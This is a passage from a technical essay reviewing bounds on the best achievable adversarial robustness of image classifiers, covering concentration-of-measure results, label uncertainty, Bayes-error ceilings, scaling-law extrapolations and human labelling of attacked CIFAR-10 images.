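In this argument, an answer is wrong if it differs from the true label of the altered input, whereas $V^*$ uses the label of the original input. The two definitions agree if no permitted change alters the true class.

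A standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, concentrates in this way. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, start from a classical theorem about it, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions of probability $\alpha$, half-spaces grow the least when we add everything within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$. (A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary.) They grow to a probability of

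$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose that a classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. With a budget of 2, the adversary can push in every input whose first coordinate is above 0.33, or 37% of them. An error region of any other shape grows at least as much, so every classifier with a clean error of 1% has a robust error of at least 37%.

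The number of coordinates determines how small the change is relative to the input, although it does not appear in the formula. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical input has a length of about 100, so the adversary changes it by only 2%.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the same effect with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point lies on, and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million new points. Yet an attack that moved points along the sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that for any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the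 average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions.

### Why these bounds need a minimum clean error

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of the bound. Let $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ be the smallest probability that a region of probability at least $\alpha$ can have after expansion by $\varepsilon$. A classifier with clean error $\alpha$ has a robust error of at least $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. The bound is zero when $\alpha=0$, because a perfect classifier has no error region to expand.

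In the spheres example, with a budget of 0.14, any classifier that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere has a robust error there of at least about 79%. But a classifier that checks whether a point's length is above 1.15 makes no errors, even under attack, so $V^*$ is zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with quadratic neurons that learned a perfect solution of this kind when it had unlimited data. With a million training points, the same design had an extremely low error rate but was still vulnerable to attack.

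A concentration bound would limit $V^*$ only if we knew that every classifier had a clean error of at least $\alpha$. In practice, researchers set $\alpha$ to the error of the best current networks, but a better network could have a lower error. The dual bounds don't need this assumption, because they come from conflicts between classes.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the assumption by counting changes in the predicted label instead of errors. They suppose that a generator produces every image from a list of Gaussian random numbers, and that moving those numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no label makes up more than half of a classifier's answers, the share of images whose predicted label the adversary can change with a budget of $\eta$ is at least

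$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If an attack can change the prediction on an image, that image counts as a robust error, because either the original prediction or the changed one is wrong. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives one label more than half the time is wrong on at least 40% of unaltered images. Under this model of the data, every hard classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 40% at a budget of $2L$.

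That is a real lower bound for hard classifiers, but only for images from such a generator. The bound also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore point out that if small changes don't fool people, no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images. Prescott and colleagues also list Elvis Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) among proofs of limits that depend on assumptions about the data distribution.

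### Measuring concentration in images

To test whether real images concentrate, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for the region of a given size that grows the least. They could not search all regions, so for the $\ell_\infty$ norm they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured how much this region grew on separate test images. They proved that the best region of this type approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images increase together, but their search method may not find it.

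Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead. They took the directions in which the images vary most, adjusted them to suit the norm, and kept the half-space whose probability grew least when expanded by the perturbation budget. For Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, a starting region of probability 5% and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, the smallest possible probability after expansion is 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.37% and the box search 89.75%.

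These are the sizes of the regions on test images, before and after expansion:

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% to 8.13% | 5.14% to 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |

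The darkest 5% of photographs are an example of a region that grows this slowly. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can change an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so the expanded region gains only images that were already almost dark enough to be in it.

The theorem linking clean error to robust error is proved, but the percentages are estimated from samples. Any region that a search finds gives an upper bound on $h$, and therefore on the robust error that concentration can force. A better search can only lower that bound. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated their figures as estimated lower bounds on the robust error of existing classifiers, which is right only if their search was nearly optimal. Setting the minimum clean error to that of Mądry and colleagues' network, they estimated that robust error must be at least 8.28% on MNIST and 29.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with the network's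 error under attack of 10.70% and 52.96%. They concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit. The half-space results make this very doubtful, since a region of about the same size grew to only 1.75%.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration adds at most about one percentage point to the error of a classifier that misclassifies about 5% of images. Attacks add about 20 points to the error of the leading RobustBench network. Mahloujifar and colleagues had concluded that concentration was not the only cause of vulnerability, and Prescott and colleagues say that it is not an important one. Zhao doubts that high-dimensional geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

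However, the 6.28% figure is not an upper bound on $V^*$. It describes a hypothetical classifier that is wrong in the chosen half-space and agrees with the true label everywhere else, and it ignores any error caused by moving an image across the boundary between two true classes. Nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could find such a classifier.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Concentration depends only on the inputs, not on their labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that this makes the limit unrealistically mild. For two Gaussian classes, the slowest-growing error region is a half-space on the far side of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. But real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

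They therefore consider only error regions where the labels are uncertain. Their data come from CIFAR-10H, which records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The uncertainty of an image is

$$1-(\text{share for the official label})+(\text{largest share for another label}).$$

If 60% of people give a picture its official label, cat, and 30% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is $1-0.6+0.3=0.7$. The uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. It averaged less than 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

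Zhang and Evans then searched for the slowest-growing region with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, they estimated that robust accuracy at 8/255 could be at most about 82%. The estimated limit without labels was 90%, and the best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

An 82% limit on accuracy would be an 18% floor on robust error, but only for classifiers that make enough of these ambiguous mistakes. The leading network today has a clean error of 6.32%, so it is already outside this group. The search was again heuristic and used unions of boxes, so it may have missed regions that grow more slowly. I would treat 82% as a rough guess at what networks that make the usual kinds of mistakes can achieve, not as a limit on $V^*$.

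Images with ambiguous labels don't seem to explain much of the robust error. Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The maximum possible was 60.7%, which would have required the network to be wrong on every image it skipped.

### A ceiling from the Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The best published figure they knew of was 62.84%, so if the bound is correct, better certified training could have added less than five percentage points.

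The first step blurs the distribution by replacing each input with a random point in the ball around it. Blurring can make the classes overlap, and it provably never lowers the Bayes error. In a two-dimensional problem with crescent-shaped classes, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% at a budget of 0.15. The Bayes error of the blurred data is a dual lower bound on $V^*$, because an adversary could move each input at random within its ball. The bound is probably weak, since a random move is rarely the most harmful.

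The 67.49% comes from a further step that does not give a valid floor. Zhang and Sun take the best classifier for the blurred data and count every blurred input near its decision boundary as an error. This applies the budget once to blur the data and again to attack it. Suppose all pigs are at $-1.2$ on a number line, all airliners are at 1.2, and the budget is 1. A classifier that answers "pig" below zero makes no errors under attack, so $V^*$ is 0. Blurring spreads the pigs evenly from $-2.2$ to $-0.2$ and the airliners from 0.2 to 2.2. The formula then counts everything between $-0.8$ and 0.8 as an error, or 30% of the blurred data.

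The calculation also requires the probability density of each class, which Zhang and Sun estimate by placing a smooth bump on every image and summing the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes probably depends more on the width of the bumps than on the images.

Attack results suggest that the 67.49% ceiling on robust accuracy at 2/255 is wrong. The leading RobustBench network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255. If 67.49% were a true limit, AutoAttack must have missed errors on more than 6% of the images.

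Zhang and Sun also derive limits from a stricter definition of robustness, under which a classifier fails on any input that could have more than one label. If a picture is a cat with probability 0.99 and a dog with probability 0.01, the best classifier is wrong on it 1% of the time, but the stricter definition counts the picture as a certain failure. These limits don't apply to the usual robust error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to classifiers that need to resist only most of the permitted changes, and finds that the Bayes error limits their accuracy too, but only as much as it would with a much smaller budget.

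### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far adversarial training could go with more computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With training images of perfect quality, one of these has the form

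$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, and $E$ remains.

The formulas predicted the loss well for two sets of synthetic images left out of one of the fits. They also showed that the previous record network was too large for its training data. A network less than a third the size, trained with the same computing power, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger training run produced the network that still leads RobustBench.

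With unlimited computing power and perfect images, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching about that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

The plateau is an extrapolation far beyond the data for one family of networks trained in one way. Even if the prediction is correct, it does not prove Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. If these networks could approach a robust error of 10%, $V^*$ would be at most 10%, and a different architecture or training method might do better.

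### People's errors on attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, to see whether the plateau came from the data. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The people classified about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% better on the unaltered versions.

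If people classified all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted plateau, but the attack was designed to fool the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The 90.46% is therefore more like an upper bound on human robust accuracy, whereas the plateau is for networks facing attacks designed against them. Only three people were tested, all from the team, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

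Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

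Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network still fails on about a fifth of the remaining images, most of which people can recognise.

### When an attack changes the true class

Robust error always uses the original label. If the adversary changes an image of a horse so that everyone would call it a deer, a classifier must still answer "horse", and one that matched human judgement perfectly would count as wrong.

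This can make $V^*$ positive even when every label is certain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, those below zero are labeled "pig" and the rest "airliner", and the budget is 0.1. The adversary can push every input within 0.1 of zero across the boundary. No classifier has a robust error below 10%, and the one that always gives the true label achieves exactly 10%. If we instead compared each answer with the true label of the altered input, as the concentration theorems do, that classifier would have no errors and the optimal value would be zero.

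The invalid images suggest that some of this happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they don't prove that $V^*$ is above zero. To force an error, the adversary needs a real picture of a deer that it can move to the same point as the horse. People's answers show that the altered horse looks like a deer, but they don't show that any real photograph of a deer lies within 8/255 of it. If none does, a classifier could still answer "horse" by using traces of the original that people overlook. Such pairs of horse and deer photographs are absent or very rare in the dataset, but the population might contain them.

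If such conflicts are common, part of the remaining robust error comes from how the problem is defined, and reducing that part would mean teaching networks to ignore changes that people consider meaningful. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images, so networks may already be learning from wrong labels. They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the true class.

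Removing images only partly solves the problem, because the list of 727 comes from attacks on a single network. An attack on another network might leave some of those images recognisable and make others unrecognisable. An attack restricted to changes that preserve an image's class would avoid this, but it needs a rule for when the class has changed, and so far the only reliable test is to ask people.
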